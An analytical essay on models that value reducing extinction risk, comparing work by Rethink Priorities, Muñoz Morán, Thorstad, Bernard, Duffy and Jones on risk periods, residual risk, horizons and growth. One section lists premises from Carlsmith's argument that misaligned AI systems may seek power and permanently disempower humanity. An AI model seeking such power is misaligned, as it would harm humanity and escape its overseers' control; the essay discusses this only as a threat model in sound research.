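Muñoz Morán's figures show how much this disagreement matters. If the annual risk stays at 0.2229% forever, humanity's expected future is worth about 450 years of present-day value. If the risk drops to 0.01% after a century, the future is worth about 8,100. A project that raises the chance of the safer path by a tenth of a basis point is therefore worth 0.00001 × 7,650, or about 0.08 years. The fifty-year project in the table, which lowers the chance of extinction by about the same amount, is worth 0.0884. The first project gains no advantage from having a permanent effect, because the second also helps humanity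 survive until the risk falls, which would happen anyway.

Suppose instead that the safe future has only a 50% chance of arriving, and that otherwise the risk never falls. The fifty-year project is then worth about 0.047 years, the average of 0.0884 and 0.0047, but the project that makes the safe future more likely is still worth about 0.08. The disagreement is therefore over whether safety depends on the project. If aligned superintelligence is nearly inevitable as long as humanity survives, the CCM's assumption that a risk reduction lasts a few decades makes little difference. But if aligned superintelligence could easily fail to happen, and particular projects affect whether it does, the CCM undervalues those projects.

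The team's advice works well for the first view but poorly for the second. If the user sets later risks very low, they are low with or without the project, so the user presumably has to enter the boost as a slightly lower risk in the coming decades.

### When AI ends a measure or makes it last

Advanced AI could also change how long ordinary measures last. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. If AI could design a harmful sequence that resembles nothing on the list, this check would lose much of its value as soon as such tools spread, even if the law still required it. But AI could also make screening so cheap and accurate that manufacturers build it into every DNA-making machine, and screening might then continue even after the organisation that campaigned for it had closed.

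AI could also shorten or extend a reduction in nuclear risk. Two governments might agree to take their missiles off high alert, giving their leaders more time to recognise a false alarm. AI that could find hidden submarines would make each side fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack, and both might go back on alert. AI that could reliably detect cheating would make the agreement easier to keep.

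Muñoz Morán's AI safety example is a law that restricts the computing power available for AI, which people expect a new government to overturn after five years. It could stop working sooner if developers learned to train dangerous systems with less computing power. But if transformative AI arrived while the law was in force, the law might determine which systems came to exist, and repealing it later would not undo that. For a transition risk like this one, how long the law lasts matters less than whether it is in force when transformative AI arrives. A five-year law passed in 2026 would cover an arrival in 2029 but not one in 2033.

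A user who expects AI to make a measure obsolete can calculate the measure's persistence from an AI timeline. Suppose a measure starts in 2026 and would otherwise last fifty years, and that AI is again equally likely to arrive in 2029, 2033 or 2060. The measure then lasts 3, 7 or 34 years, an average of about 15.

Lock-in makes average persistence misleading. If there is also a one in ten chance that AI preserves the measure for 2,000 years, its average persistence rises to about 213 years. Entering 213 years into the scenario with one risk period would overstate the measure's value more than threefold, because most of the extra years come after the danger has passed. If AI leaves the century-long risk period unchanged, calculating the value of each case separately and then averaging gives about 0.055 years of present-day value.

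In Rethink Priorities' newer model, users combine both possibilities in a single AI multiplier for each fund. A value below 1 means that AI makes the fund's work less effective on balance. If a user gives a 60% chance to AI destroying three quarters of a fund's effect and a 40% chance to AI doubling it, the multiplier is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 2, or 0.95. This is close to 1, the value for no effect, even though the user expects AI to have a large effect either way.

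## When the risk period ends and how much risk remains

By Muñoz Morán's figures, a project that lowers risk for fifty years is worth about 19 times as much if the danger ends after a century as if it never ends. The time-of-perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it gets through. A model that includes this hypothesis needs values for the length of the risk period and the residual risk, meaning the annual risk that remains afterwards. Both are very hard to estimate, and the residual risk can change the result by a factor of thousands.

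### If the danger never ends

Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski devised a simple model of the value of reducing extinction risk, which Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, took up and extended. It counts in centuries. Every century is worth the same amount *v*, the risk of extinction in each century is a constant *r*, and nothing has value after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

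*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like the present one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose that a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. It lowers the chance of extinction by *f* × *r*. Surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*, counting the century itself and everything after it. The project is therefore worth

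*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*,

and the level of risk has dropped out. Halving a risk of 20% is worth exactly as much as halving a risk of 2%, namely half a century of present-day value. A more dangerous world gives the project more risk to remove but leaves less future to protect.

In the simple model, a project that removes a fixed proportion of the risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. This undercuts the natural argument that reducing extinction risk must be hugely important because the risk is so high. If the project instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher, because one percentage point is worth 0.01 × *v*/*r*. That is a twentieth of a century's value at a risk of 20% and half a century's at 2%.

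The model also limits the value of the work, because removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life, or about 800 billion life-years for a population of 8 billion. A project that removes a trillionth of the risk is therefore worth less than one life-year, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

He tries two fixes before turning to the risk period. The first assumes that value grows linearly from one century to the next. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth half a century at a risk of 20% but 50 centuries at 0.2%, so growth helps far more for people who think the risk is low. The second assumes that the project cuts risk by 10% in every century, but at a risk of 20% even that is worth only five ninths of a century.

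### A danger that passes

In the version with a risk period, risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then falls to a residual level *r*ₗ. Write *V*(safe) for the value of a future that faces only the residual risk, which is roughly *v*/*r*ₗ. A project that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk is now worth

*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*(safe).

The first term covers what people gain during the risk period and can never exceed one century's value. Anything astronomical has to come from the second term, which is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by what safety is worth. Thorstad concludes that the case needs a short risk period and a very low residual risk, and needs both together. His results for a 10% cut in a risk of 20%, in centuries of present-day value, are these:

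| Residual risk per century | Risk period of 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

His text gives 160 for a residual risk of 0.1%, but his formula gives 16. If the risk period lasts fifty centuries, the residual risk makes no visible difference, because humanity is very unlikely to survive that long.

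The second term partly restores the argument that high risk makes the work more valuable. If the risk period lasts one century, the term is *f* × *r* × *V*(safe), so doubling the risk doubles the value of the project. For longer periods, *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) rises with *r* until *r* reaches 1/*N* and falls after that. At 20% a century, a little more risk makes the work more valuable if the risk period lasts less than five centuries and less valuable if it lasts longer. Someone can therefore consistently believe that the risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable if they expect AI to end the risk period within decades, but not if they expect it to last a thousand years.

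Muñoz Morán's residual risk of 0.01% a year is about 1% a century, so it belongs in the top, least favourable row of this table.

### Reasons to expect an end

The fact that existential risk is high today gives us no reason to expect it to fall. If new technology created the danger, more powerful technology might well increase it. Thorstad examines three arguments that risk will still fall.

One is that humanity will grow wiser. He finds this thin on detail and tries to estimate the size of one part of it. If countries acted together, each would weigh everyone's interests instead of just those of its own citizens. This would multiply the stakes by twenty for a country with 5% of the world's population, and by less than seven for India or China, which each have more than 15%. The argument requires a much larger multiplier than either of these.

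Thorstad thinks the best argument that risk will eventually fall is an economic one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose model makes risk proportional to *C*^*ε*/*H*^*β*, where *C* is the output of consumer goods, *H* is the output of safety measures, and *ε* and *β* are constants. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so they move labour into safety. Under certain conditions, risk first rises and then falls exponentially towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger from AI and engineered pathogens grows with advances in technology and depends little on consumption. Safety research can also create risks, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it. The result also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, but each country would rather let others pay for global safety.

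The last argument is that humanity will spread to other planets. That would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes this century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all existential risks. A colony on Mars would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence. Settlements many light-years apart might protect us, but it will take millennia to establish them.

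These objections show that the positive case is incomplete, but they don't show that the hypothesis is improbable. One commenter on a summary of the paper noted that extinction risk must have been low for most of human history, or people would not be here. Anyone who thinks it is high now already believes in one sudden change, and a later fall is not obviously stranger than risk staying high permanently. Another commenter replied that rare jumps and steady upward trends both favour a risk that stays high, and that nobody can weigh these patterns without looking at the technology itself. That seems right, but Thorstad leaves out the technology that matters most, advanced AI. In a footnote, he sets aside the argument that it will end the risk period, saying that this raises too many questions for one paper.

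### Eighteen premises about AI

David Bernard examined that argument in a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities. The strong version holds that the danger today comes mainly from misaligned AI, that aligned AI would permanently reduce all existential risk to a very low level, and that reducing the risk therefore matters overwhelmingly. Bernard breaks this version into 18 premises, which he calls placeholders for further research.

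The first six premises concern present danger. Five come from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith: people will be able to build AI systems that plan and understand their strategic position, people will have strong incentives to deploy them, aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones, some misaligned systems will seek power, and some of those will permanently disempower humanity. The sixth is that other dangers will not kill everyone first. The last seven premises concern the value of the future and the moral theory used to measure it. They include the claims that animals and digital minds will not have terrible lives, that humanity will not meet aliens, and that future lives count almost as much as present ones.

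Only the five in between bear directly on whether AI ends the risk period:

- Aligned AI is capable enough to solve the other existential risks. Bernard doubts that it could nearly eliminate great-power war or supervolcanoes, and notes that AI might speed up arms races.
- It also prevents any later misaligned AI. This might require people to give up freedoms they want to keep.
- It stays aligned indefinitely, without anyone corrupting it and without its goals drifting away from humanity's.
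- No bad actor ever controls an AI that does whatever its operator intends.
- No unknown danger turns up that people, or their AI systems, fail to handle in time.

He gives no probabilities and doesn't rank the premises. The last three of the five seem the most demanding, because each is a claim about all future time. Bernard asks how anyone could prepare for a threat that nobody can yet conceive of.

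As an illustration, Bernard multiplies the probabilities of the premises. If all 18 are necessary and independent, and each has a 50% chance of being true, the conclusion has about a 0.0004% chance of being true. At 75% each, the chance is 0.56%. He concludes that a low probability for the strong version is reasonable, and that anyone who relies on it alone must be willing to act on a chance below 1%.

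He supplies some of the replies himself. Multiplying a long list of probabilities tends to give too low a figure, because people rarely raise their estimate for each step enough to account for the earlier steps having succeeded. The premises are also correlated, since an AI that can prevent engineered pandemics can probably also stop a rival AI. Some premises may be unnecessary, and the risk period could end without AI. The length of the list also exaggerates the doubt about the risk period, because only five of the premises are relevant to it. If each of those is 75% likely, there is a 24% chance that all five hold, even if they are independent.

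How strong those five must be depends on the residual risk a model uses. Residual risk close to zero requires an AI that stays aligned forever and overlooks nothing. Risk could still fall from 20% to 1% a century even if there were an occasional failure.

Some supporters are far more confident than Bernard. One he quotes thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach a robustly safe state. Bernard grants that a 10% chance could be enough for an expected-value argument, given how many lives might follow.

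### How low the residual risk goes

At Muñoz Morán's residual risk of 0.01% a year, humanity survives another 10,000 years on average after the risk period ends. The chance of surviving a million years is 0.9999 to the millionth power, or about 10⁻⁴³. A commenter on his report objected that this rate practically rules out a long-lived technological civilisation. The rate also implies that people who had already survived two million years would still face the same one in 10,000 chance of extinction in the next year as people living just after the risk period ended.

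Muñoz Morán replied that a 0.01% annual risk means a 99% chance of surviving each century, which some readers would find optimistic. He had no strong intuition about the right figure and agreed that risk is unlikely to stay constant over long eras. Other participants cited a guess of one in a million per century for the long run. The table below shows results for different residual risks, assuming a 20% risk spread over the first century and a constant value for each year after it. The project again removes a ten-thousandth of the existing risk for a single year.

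| Residual risk per year | Chance of surviving a further million years | Value of the project, in years of present-day value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴³ | 0.0018 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.018 |
| 1 in a million | 37% | 0.18 |
| 1 in 100 million (one in a million per century) | 99% | 18 |

The project and the present danger are the same in every row. The estimate grows ten-thousandfold because of an assumption about a period that begins a hundred years from now, for which there is no direct evidence.

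The same commenter proposed a residual risk that declines. Suppose the risk per century, *r*, is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is the average of (1 − *r*)^*n* over those values, which is 1/(*n* + 1). Humanity then has a one in two chance of dying out in the first century, a one in three chance in the second if it survives the first, and a one in four chance in the third if it survives the second. The true risk stays the same, but survival is evidence that it is low, so a modeller should expect less danger the longer humanity lasts.

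A one in two chance of extinction in the first century is far too pessimistic a starting point, as the commenter recognised, but the sequence can start at a lower risk. If the residual risk is 1/100 in the first century after the risk period, 1/101 in the second, 1/102 in the third and so on, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is 99/(*n* + 99). The chance of surviving a further million years is then about 1%, compared with 10⁻⁴³ if the risk stayed at 1/100 per century.

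If each century is worth the same, switching from constant to declining risk raises a project's value by less than a factor of five over the first million years. In that time, humanity can expect to survive about 460 centuries with the declining risk and about 99 with the constant one. Most of the extra survival comes in a small share of possible futures. The objection to constant risk is sound, but the starting level and the speed of the decline matter more than whether risk declines at all. With the declining risk, the expected total also has no upper limit. Muñoz Morán's proof that the value is finite doesn't apply, because it requires that risk does not fall to zero. But the total grows extremely slowly, reaching roughly 1,100 centuries after a billion years.

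Adding a second risk period lowers a project's value surprisingly little. Muñoz Morán reports a drop of only about a quarter under his default settings, and his constant-value figures for a one-year project fall by 18%. If the first and second periods each carry a 20% risk, the second removes a fifth of the value that would come after it and none of the value before it. Ten such periods would leave about 11% of the value that comes after them, and a single period with a 90% risk would leave 10%. For a user who expects another danger after AI, the severity of that danger therefore matters more than its existence.

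### The biosecurity estimate, before and after

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) concludes that reducing the risk of extinction from biological weapons would probably cost between 10 cents and tens of dollars per life-year saved. They assume that spending $250 billion would reduce this risk by 1%, and that the future holds 10¹⁶ life-years, with 10 billion people living on Earth for a million years. They use three methods to estimate the expected number of extinction-level biological catastrophes per century. To get the cost per life-year, they divide the $250 billion by the product of the expected number of catastrophes, the life-years lost in each and the 1% reduction.

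Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, recalculates the estimate. One of the mistakes he identifies is to ignore background risk: people saved from a biological catastrophe may still die out from something else. Another is to value a cut in cumulative risk over the whole future when a project can realistically affect only the risk in nearby centuries. (The third concerns the size of the future population.) His results, in dollars per life-year, are:

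| Catastrophes expected per century | Original estimate | 20% total risk, threat cut in every century | 20% total risk, threat cut this century only | 1% total risk, threat cut this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | 0.125 to 5 | 50 to 200 | 250 to 1,000 | 13 to 50 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | 31 to 1,600 | 12,500 to 625,000 | 60,000 to 3.1 million | 3,000 to 150,000 |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | 18 to 50 | 7,100 to 20,000 | 35,000 to 100,000 | 1,800 to 5,000 |

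Two figures in the first row are wrong. At 0.005 catastrophes per century, the original formula gives $0.50, not $5. The $13 should be $25, because biological risk cannot be 2% a century if the total is only 1%.

Thorstad puts the best global health work at about $100 per life-year, based on GiveWell's estimates and excluding long-run benefits. Under the original estimate, existential risk work is far more cost-effective than that, except at the low end of the second method. If the risk is 20% in every century and a project lowers it only in this one, health work is more cost-effective under all three methods.

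The last two columns change only the assumed value of surviving this century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie in effect treat it as worth 10,000 centuries. If every century carries a 20% risk, surviving this one is worth only five centuries, so the cost rises by a factor of 2,000. At a 1% risk, it is worth 100 centuries, and the cost rises by a factor of 100. These corrections are large, but the results of the three methods of estimating the threat differ by even more, with the highest figure 12,500 times the lowest.

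The recalculation also depends on the danger never ending. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each century after. Surviving this century is then worth about 6,300 expected centuries within the million years, and the third method gives $28 to $79 per life-year, close to the original. Thorstad acknowledges that the paper mostly sets aside the time-of-perils hypothesis.

The same qualification applies to Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom, who argued that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom assumes that a billion people live on Earth for a billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives in total. Thorstad replies that even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long requires a risk of about two in a million per century, some 100,000 times lower than many estimates for this century. A seemingly tiny change in cumulative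 risk therefore requires a very large change in the risk per century.

If the dangerous period is short, reducing one century's risk lowers the cumulative risk by nearly as much. For example, if the risk is 10% in each of three centuries and zero afterwards, a project that cuts the first century's risk by 0.01 percentage points lowers the cumulative risk by 0.0081 points, or about four fifths as much. Thorstad has accepted that his arguments are weaker if the time-of-perils hypothesis is true, but maintains that they still matter somewhat.

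### A small chance of lasting safety

Even a small chance that extinction risk will end can make surviving this century much more valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk drops to zero after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% per century forever. Surviving this century is then worth 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 5, or about 1,005 centuries, in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's million-year future. More than 99% of that value comes from the case where the risk drops to zero. Thorstad's correction falls from 2,000-fold to tenfold, and the third method gives roughly $180 to $500 per life-year.

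Averaging the value of possible futures gives a much higher result than calculating with the average risk, because the safest futures are also the longest. This is a strong objection to using a single best guess for residual risk. But biosecurity still costs $180 to $500 per life-year, more than Thorstad's $100 benchmark for health work. It would cost less than the benchmark only if the model assumed a larger future, a greater threat or a better chance of safety.

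Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on these models, took the argument much further. He assumed that spending $250 billion would reduce risk by 0.01 percentage points and that the future holds 10²⁸ lives. Even if the time-of-perils hypothesis had only a one in a trillion chance of being true, the spending would save an expected four lives per dollar, compared with one life per $4,000 for the best health charities.

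Grilo later changed his mind. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* he accepts that the future may have astronomical expected value but denies that preventing nearterm extinction makes the astronomical outcomes noticeably more likely. Preventing extinction takes probability away from futures with almost no value, and he expects nearly all of it to go to futures that are only slightly better, such as one in which the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. He argues by analogy that a pen that disappears from a desk within ten minutes is probably still in the house, although light could have travelled 180 million kilometres in that time. He remains sceptical even if the long-run risk falls to zero.

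As an example, Grilo lets the shift in probability fall off as e^(−*v*), where *v* is the value of the future in lives. The contribution of a future worth *v* is then proportional to *v* × e^(−*v*), which is effectively zero for astronomical values, but also for a future of only a thousand lives. Taken literally, the formula implies that stopping a pandemic that would have killed everyone does not make it more likely that billions of people are alive the following year. Grilo says the exact shape doesn't matter, but his argument requires an equally steep fall at some point, and he gives no mechanism for it.

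In the models described here, a world that escapes a pandemic in 2035 faces the same odds in 2036 as any other world that has reached that year. If one in ten of those worlds lasts a million years, so does one in ten of the rescued ones. Grilo can fairly ask for evidence of this, since nobody has measured it. Rescued worlds may even do worse, because a civilisation saved by a single biosecurity project was probably fragile and may succumb to the next danger. That would justify a discount. If rescued worlds faced a 50% risk over the following century, compared with 20% for other worlds, and both were safe afterwards, the long-run value of the rescue would fall by about three eighths. It would fall by a factor of a million only if almost every rescued world died out soon anyway.

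## How far ahead value is counted

To estimate the value of preventing extinction, a modeller has to decide how risky each future year is, how much each year is worth, and which year is the last to count, called the model's horizon. Two modellers can agree on every risk, including the residual risk, and still get very different estimates because one counts only the years through their great-grandchildren's lifetimes and the other counts far enough ahead for people to spread across the galaxy.

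### A thousand years on Earth

Rethink Priorities says it stops the CCM's count in 3023, with a population limited by what Earth can support, because the future is extremely uncertain. One commenter thought a thousand years was far too short for anyone who gives all future people equal weight, but several times too long for the "common-sense" case for reducing extinction risk.

The default thousand-year horizon is a compromise that suits neither users who count the whole future nor those who count only the next 150 years. In Muñoz Morán's example with one risk period and constant value, humanity's expected future is worth about 8,100 years of present-day value. A thousand-year horizon includes about 780 of them, and a 150-year horizon about 130. The default therefore leaves out about nine tenths of the value the first group cares about and includes six times as much as the second group would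 count. These errors are small by the standards of this subject, but they become enormous if the population grows.

### Settlement at constant speed

Rethink Priorities found that if users extend the CCM's horizon far enough for people to settle other star systems, the results depend mostly on the speed of expansion and the time until extinction. The value of an individual life makes little difference.

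The geometry explains why. Suppose that settlement starts now and spreads at speed *s*. After *t* years it fills a sphere with a volume of (4/3)π*s*³*t*³. If each unit of volume contains *n* habitable systems and each system supports *p* people, the population grows with the cube of time, and the total number of life-years before extinction in year *T* is

(π/3) × *n* × *p* × *s*³ × *T*⁴.

Doubling the number of people per system doubles this total. Doubling the speed multiplies it by 8, and doubling the time until extinction multiplies it by 16.

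These powers also explain why a few rare samples account for most of the average. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that settlers spread at a thousandth of the speed of light and a 0.1% chance that they spread at half the speed of light. The fast case is 500 times faster, so it contains 500³, or 125 million, times as many life-years. Weighted by probability, it still contributes about 125,000 times as much to the average as the slow case.

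Uncertainty about the date of extinction has a similar effect. If the annual risk is constant and the speed is known, the longest-lived 1% of futures account for about half of the average value, whatever the level of risk. The average is about a hundred times the value of the median future.

A user's guess about the highest conceivable speed can therefore matter more than all their beliefs about likely speeds. Rethink Priorities says that results too extreme to fit on its charts could still account for a large share of the expected value, even for less speculative projects. It sensibly concludes that the bounds of each distribution deserve much more attention, since they are often somewhat arbitrary.

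Cubic growth is a rough assumption. The CCM can represent a population that stays constant or one that grows with the cube of time, but nothing in between, and the team says the cubic assumption fails in the very far future. The disc of the Milky Way is only about a thousand light-years thick near the Sun, so a much larger sphere would contain mostly empty space above and below it. The population would then grow at a rate closer to the square of time.

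### Five paths of growth

Muñoz Morán compares constant value with four paths on which value grows. The table gives his results, in years of present-day value, for a project that removes a ten-thousandth of the existing risk for five years.

| Risk profile | Constant | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 0.000498 | 0.00274 | 0.0250 | 0.337 | 180 |
| One risk period, then low risk | 0.00887 | 0.911 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |

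With one risk period, switching from constant value to cubic growth multiplies the project's value by about 6 million. The report's text gives a factor of 11 million, which doesn't match its table. According to the text, a project lasting up to fifty years could be worth as much as two billion years of present-day value, but the table's highest figure for fifty years is 546,000. The factor of 110 million that Clatterbuck cites, which compares cubic growth after a risk period with constant value under constant risk, does match the table.

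Growth adds much less to the project's value if the extinction risk never ends. Under constant risk, cubic growth multiplies that value by about 680 instead of 6 million, because humanity probably dies out before most of the growth happens.

If risk stays constant, the logistic path, on which value explodes and then levels off, is worth over 500 times as much as the cubic path. If risk falls after a dangerous period, it is worth only about a sixth as much. These figures imply that logistic value explodes around 450 years from now and levels off at about a million times today's value. Cubic value takes about 10,000 years to reach that level but then keeps rising. Humanity has about a 30% chance of lasting that long if the danger passes, and almost none if it doesn't. For someone who expects constant risk, the timing of growth therefore matters far more than its eventual size.

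The horizon and the growth path also magnify each other. With the same risk period and residual risk, the future up to each horizon is worth the following, again in years of present-day value:

| Horizon | Constant value | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 150 years | 130 | 780 |
| 1,000 years | 780 | 270,000 |
| 10,000 years | 5,100 | 960 million |
| 120,000 years | 8,100 | 49 billion |

Muñoz Morán stops his calculations at 120,000 years because of limits on computing power. A longer horizon would add almost nothing to these two columns. Stopping at 1,000 years instead would reduce the constant-value figure about tenfold and the cubic figure about 180,000-fold. Half of the cubic value comes from more than 37,000 years in the future, and humanity has only about a 2% chance of surviving that long under these assumptions.

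The pace of growth matters as much as its shape. In the cubic column, a year is worth 8 times as much after one century and about 1,300 times as much after ten. Muñoz Morán calls this quite optimistic and mentions that some people may find a path a thousand times slower more realistic. That path is still cubic, but after a risk period it makes the future worth only about 37% more than constant value does. The factor of 6 million therefore depends on settling space very fast and isn't the effect of settling space in general.

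### The next few generations

A funder can avoid most of these questions by counting only the next few generations. Laura Duffy's 2023 report, the source of Clatterbuck's backfire example, does this. Duffy, then in her early twenties, expected any grandchildren to live until about 120 years from then and any great-great-grandchildren until about 180 years from then. She counts the value of human lives over a period in that range, assuming that population and quality of life will be about the same as now or slightly better.

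She models twelve scenarios for a project costing $100 million. They differ in the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the size of the harm if it backfires, and the amount of risk it removes if it works. Her average results, assuming a funder who is neutral about risk, include these:

| Project | Expected basis points removed per $1 billion | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
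|---|---|---|
| Extinction scenarios 1 to 3 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 13 to 88 |
| Extinction scenarios 4 to 9 | 1.5 to 7.2 | 188 to 844 |
| Extinction scenarios 10 and 12 | 72 and 55 | 8,525 and 6,320 |
| Extinction scenario 11 | 567 | 67,125 |
| Against Malaria Foundation (bed nets) | – | 19 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | – | 73 or 1,132 |
| Reducing ammonia in shrimp farms | – | 18.5 or 1,471 |

The animal figures depend on how much welfare a hen or a shrimp can experience compared with a human. The lower figure for hens assumes that, if they are sentient, they have between 1% and 4% of a human's capacity, and the higher figure assumes an average of 29%.

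A project has to remove about 1.5 basis points of existential risk per $1 billion to be ten times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation. The simple model's shortcut gives nearly the same threshold. With 8 billion people and a 150-year horizon, survival is worth 1.2 trillion life-years, so removing one basis point per $1 billion is worth 120 DALYs per $1,000. Ten times the Against Malaria Foundation's figure is 191 DALYs per $1,000, which requires removing 1.6 basis points per $1 billion. With a 1,000-year horizon and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 0.24 basis points.

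Duffy considers scenarios 10 to 12 implausible. Without them, extinction work ranges from slightly worse than bed nets to about 44 times better, and never beats cage-free campaigns if hens have the higher capacity. These results are respectable for such a short horizon, but far too weak to support the claim that extinction risk should come before everything else.

A longer horizon would not make the work more attractive to a funder who is put off by the chance of doing harm, because counting more future people increases the harm from a backfire as well as the benefit from a success. Duffy finds that even slight aversion to making a negative difference rules out every scenario in which 45% of the possible effects are bad.

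She acknowledges that her model leaves out when a risk reduction happens and how long it lasts. It treats each project as lowering the total risk over the whole period, so an AI timeline changes her results only if the user first works out how the timeline affects that total.

### Counting only people alive now

Some economists shorten the horizon further, to the lifetimes of people already alive. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what a society should spend if its members care only about themselves. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year of average income. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

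In his baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone ten years from now, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best plan in his model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until then. The figure rises to 16.9% if the danger is five years away and falls to 10.2% if it is twenty years away. Caring about one future generation the size of the present one raises baseline spending to 29.5%.

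Jones also runs 10 million simulations with different inputs. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year across them. It is at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, usually because the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it.

These percentages look too high given his own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The formula seems to compare the benefit with only one year's spending, although the spending lasts ten years.

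If the cost covers all ten years, the baseline inputs justify no spending. Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk is above roughly 2.4%, and at 5% the best plan is to spend about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His broad conclusion therefore holds under those estimates, but not under his more cautious 1%.

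In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't rely on the argument from future generations, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

Neither argument shows that a donor should choose AI safety over bed nets. Governments that already value their citizens' lives at $10 million each have a good reason to spend more on AI risk, because a programme that saves lives at $1 million each costs far less than that. But a charity that wants its next $1,000 to do the most good has to compare such a programme with bed nets, which save a life for about $5,000.

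### A dispute over twenty orders of magnitude

The critic who thought the CCM would undervalue long-term work by a factor of more than 10²⁰ had a very different future in mind, with probes travelling at nearly the speed of light, civilisations that take stars apart for their resources, and value that comes mostly from beings other than biological humans. On this view, surviving the risk period is worth the equivalent of 10⁷⁰ happy human lives.

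The CCM also assumes that future beings will be exactly as well off as people today, which its designers think is probably pessimistic. Users who disagree, or who expect digital minds to run faster than human ones, can enter a larger population per star. One team member guessed that the expected value of surviving into the far future is infinite or undefined, in which case a factor of 10²⁰ in either direction would make no difference.

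Vasco Grilo replied that 10⁷⁰ lives would require an absurdly low risk. With today's population of about 10¹⁰ and lives of about a century, humanity would have to last 10⁶⁰ centuries, so the risk per century would have to be about 10⁻⁶⁰. The critic expected a much larger population, which would shorten the time needed, and thought the risk would quite likely fall to practically zero after the risk period. Even a modest chance of such a fall would keep the expected value close to 10⁷⁰ lives.

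Grilo made a better point about how people assign probabilities to numbers this large. Someone who can't tell 10⁵⁰ lives from 10⁷⁰ may give both about the same probability, but under a reasonable-looking distribution their probabilities can be very different. In his example, a power law, the probability density falls with the square of the value, so a future of 10⁷⁰ lives has a density 10⁴⁰ times lower than one of 10⁵⁰.

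The dispute depends almost entirely on the choice of distribution. With Grilo's power law, each tenfold step in value contributes equally to the average, so raising the largest possible future from 10⁵⁰ to 10⁷⁰ lives raises the average by only 40% (if the smallest is one life). If every tenfold step is equally probable, the same change multiplies the average by about 7 × 10¹⁹. Grilo concedes that the choice between these distributions is somewhat arbitrary. No evidence about bed nets, pathogens or AI could settle that choice, so a factor of 10²⁰ is better understood as a result of one's assumptions than as an error in the CCM.

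The critic later qualified the complaint, saying that extinction work probably isn't 10²⁰ times better than health or animal work, mainly because health and animal work also have long-run effects.

### If health work also lasts for ever

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) count all future lives equally and accept that the future may be enormous, but deny that this makes preventing extinction uniquely valuable. The usual argument that it does assumes that the population recovers from any smaller catastrophe, so only extinction has permanent effects.

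One way to compare catastrophes is to divide the share of all future lives each would destroy by the share of current lives it would destroy. Suppose governments care mainly about people alive now and have already spent money on each danger until, by their standards, another dollar does equal good whichever danger it is spent on. A donor who cares about the future should then favour the dangers with the highest ratio. Extinction has a ratio of 1 because it destroys all current and future lives. A catastrophe from which the population recovers has a lower ratio.

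Whether the population recovers depends on how survivors decide how many children to have. Alexandrie and Eden compare three models of that decision:

- If social norms set family size, losing half the population leaves it permanently half as large as it would have been. The ratio is 1.
- In the Barro-Becker model, a standard economic model of fertility, a labour shortage raises wages. Parents can afford more children but also lose more income by taking time to raise them. With the inputs the authors choose, a catastrophe that kills more than about 13% of people reduces the later population by an even larger share. The ratio is highest for a loss of about 35%.
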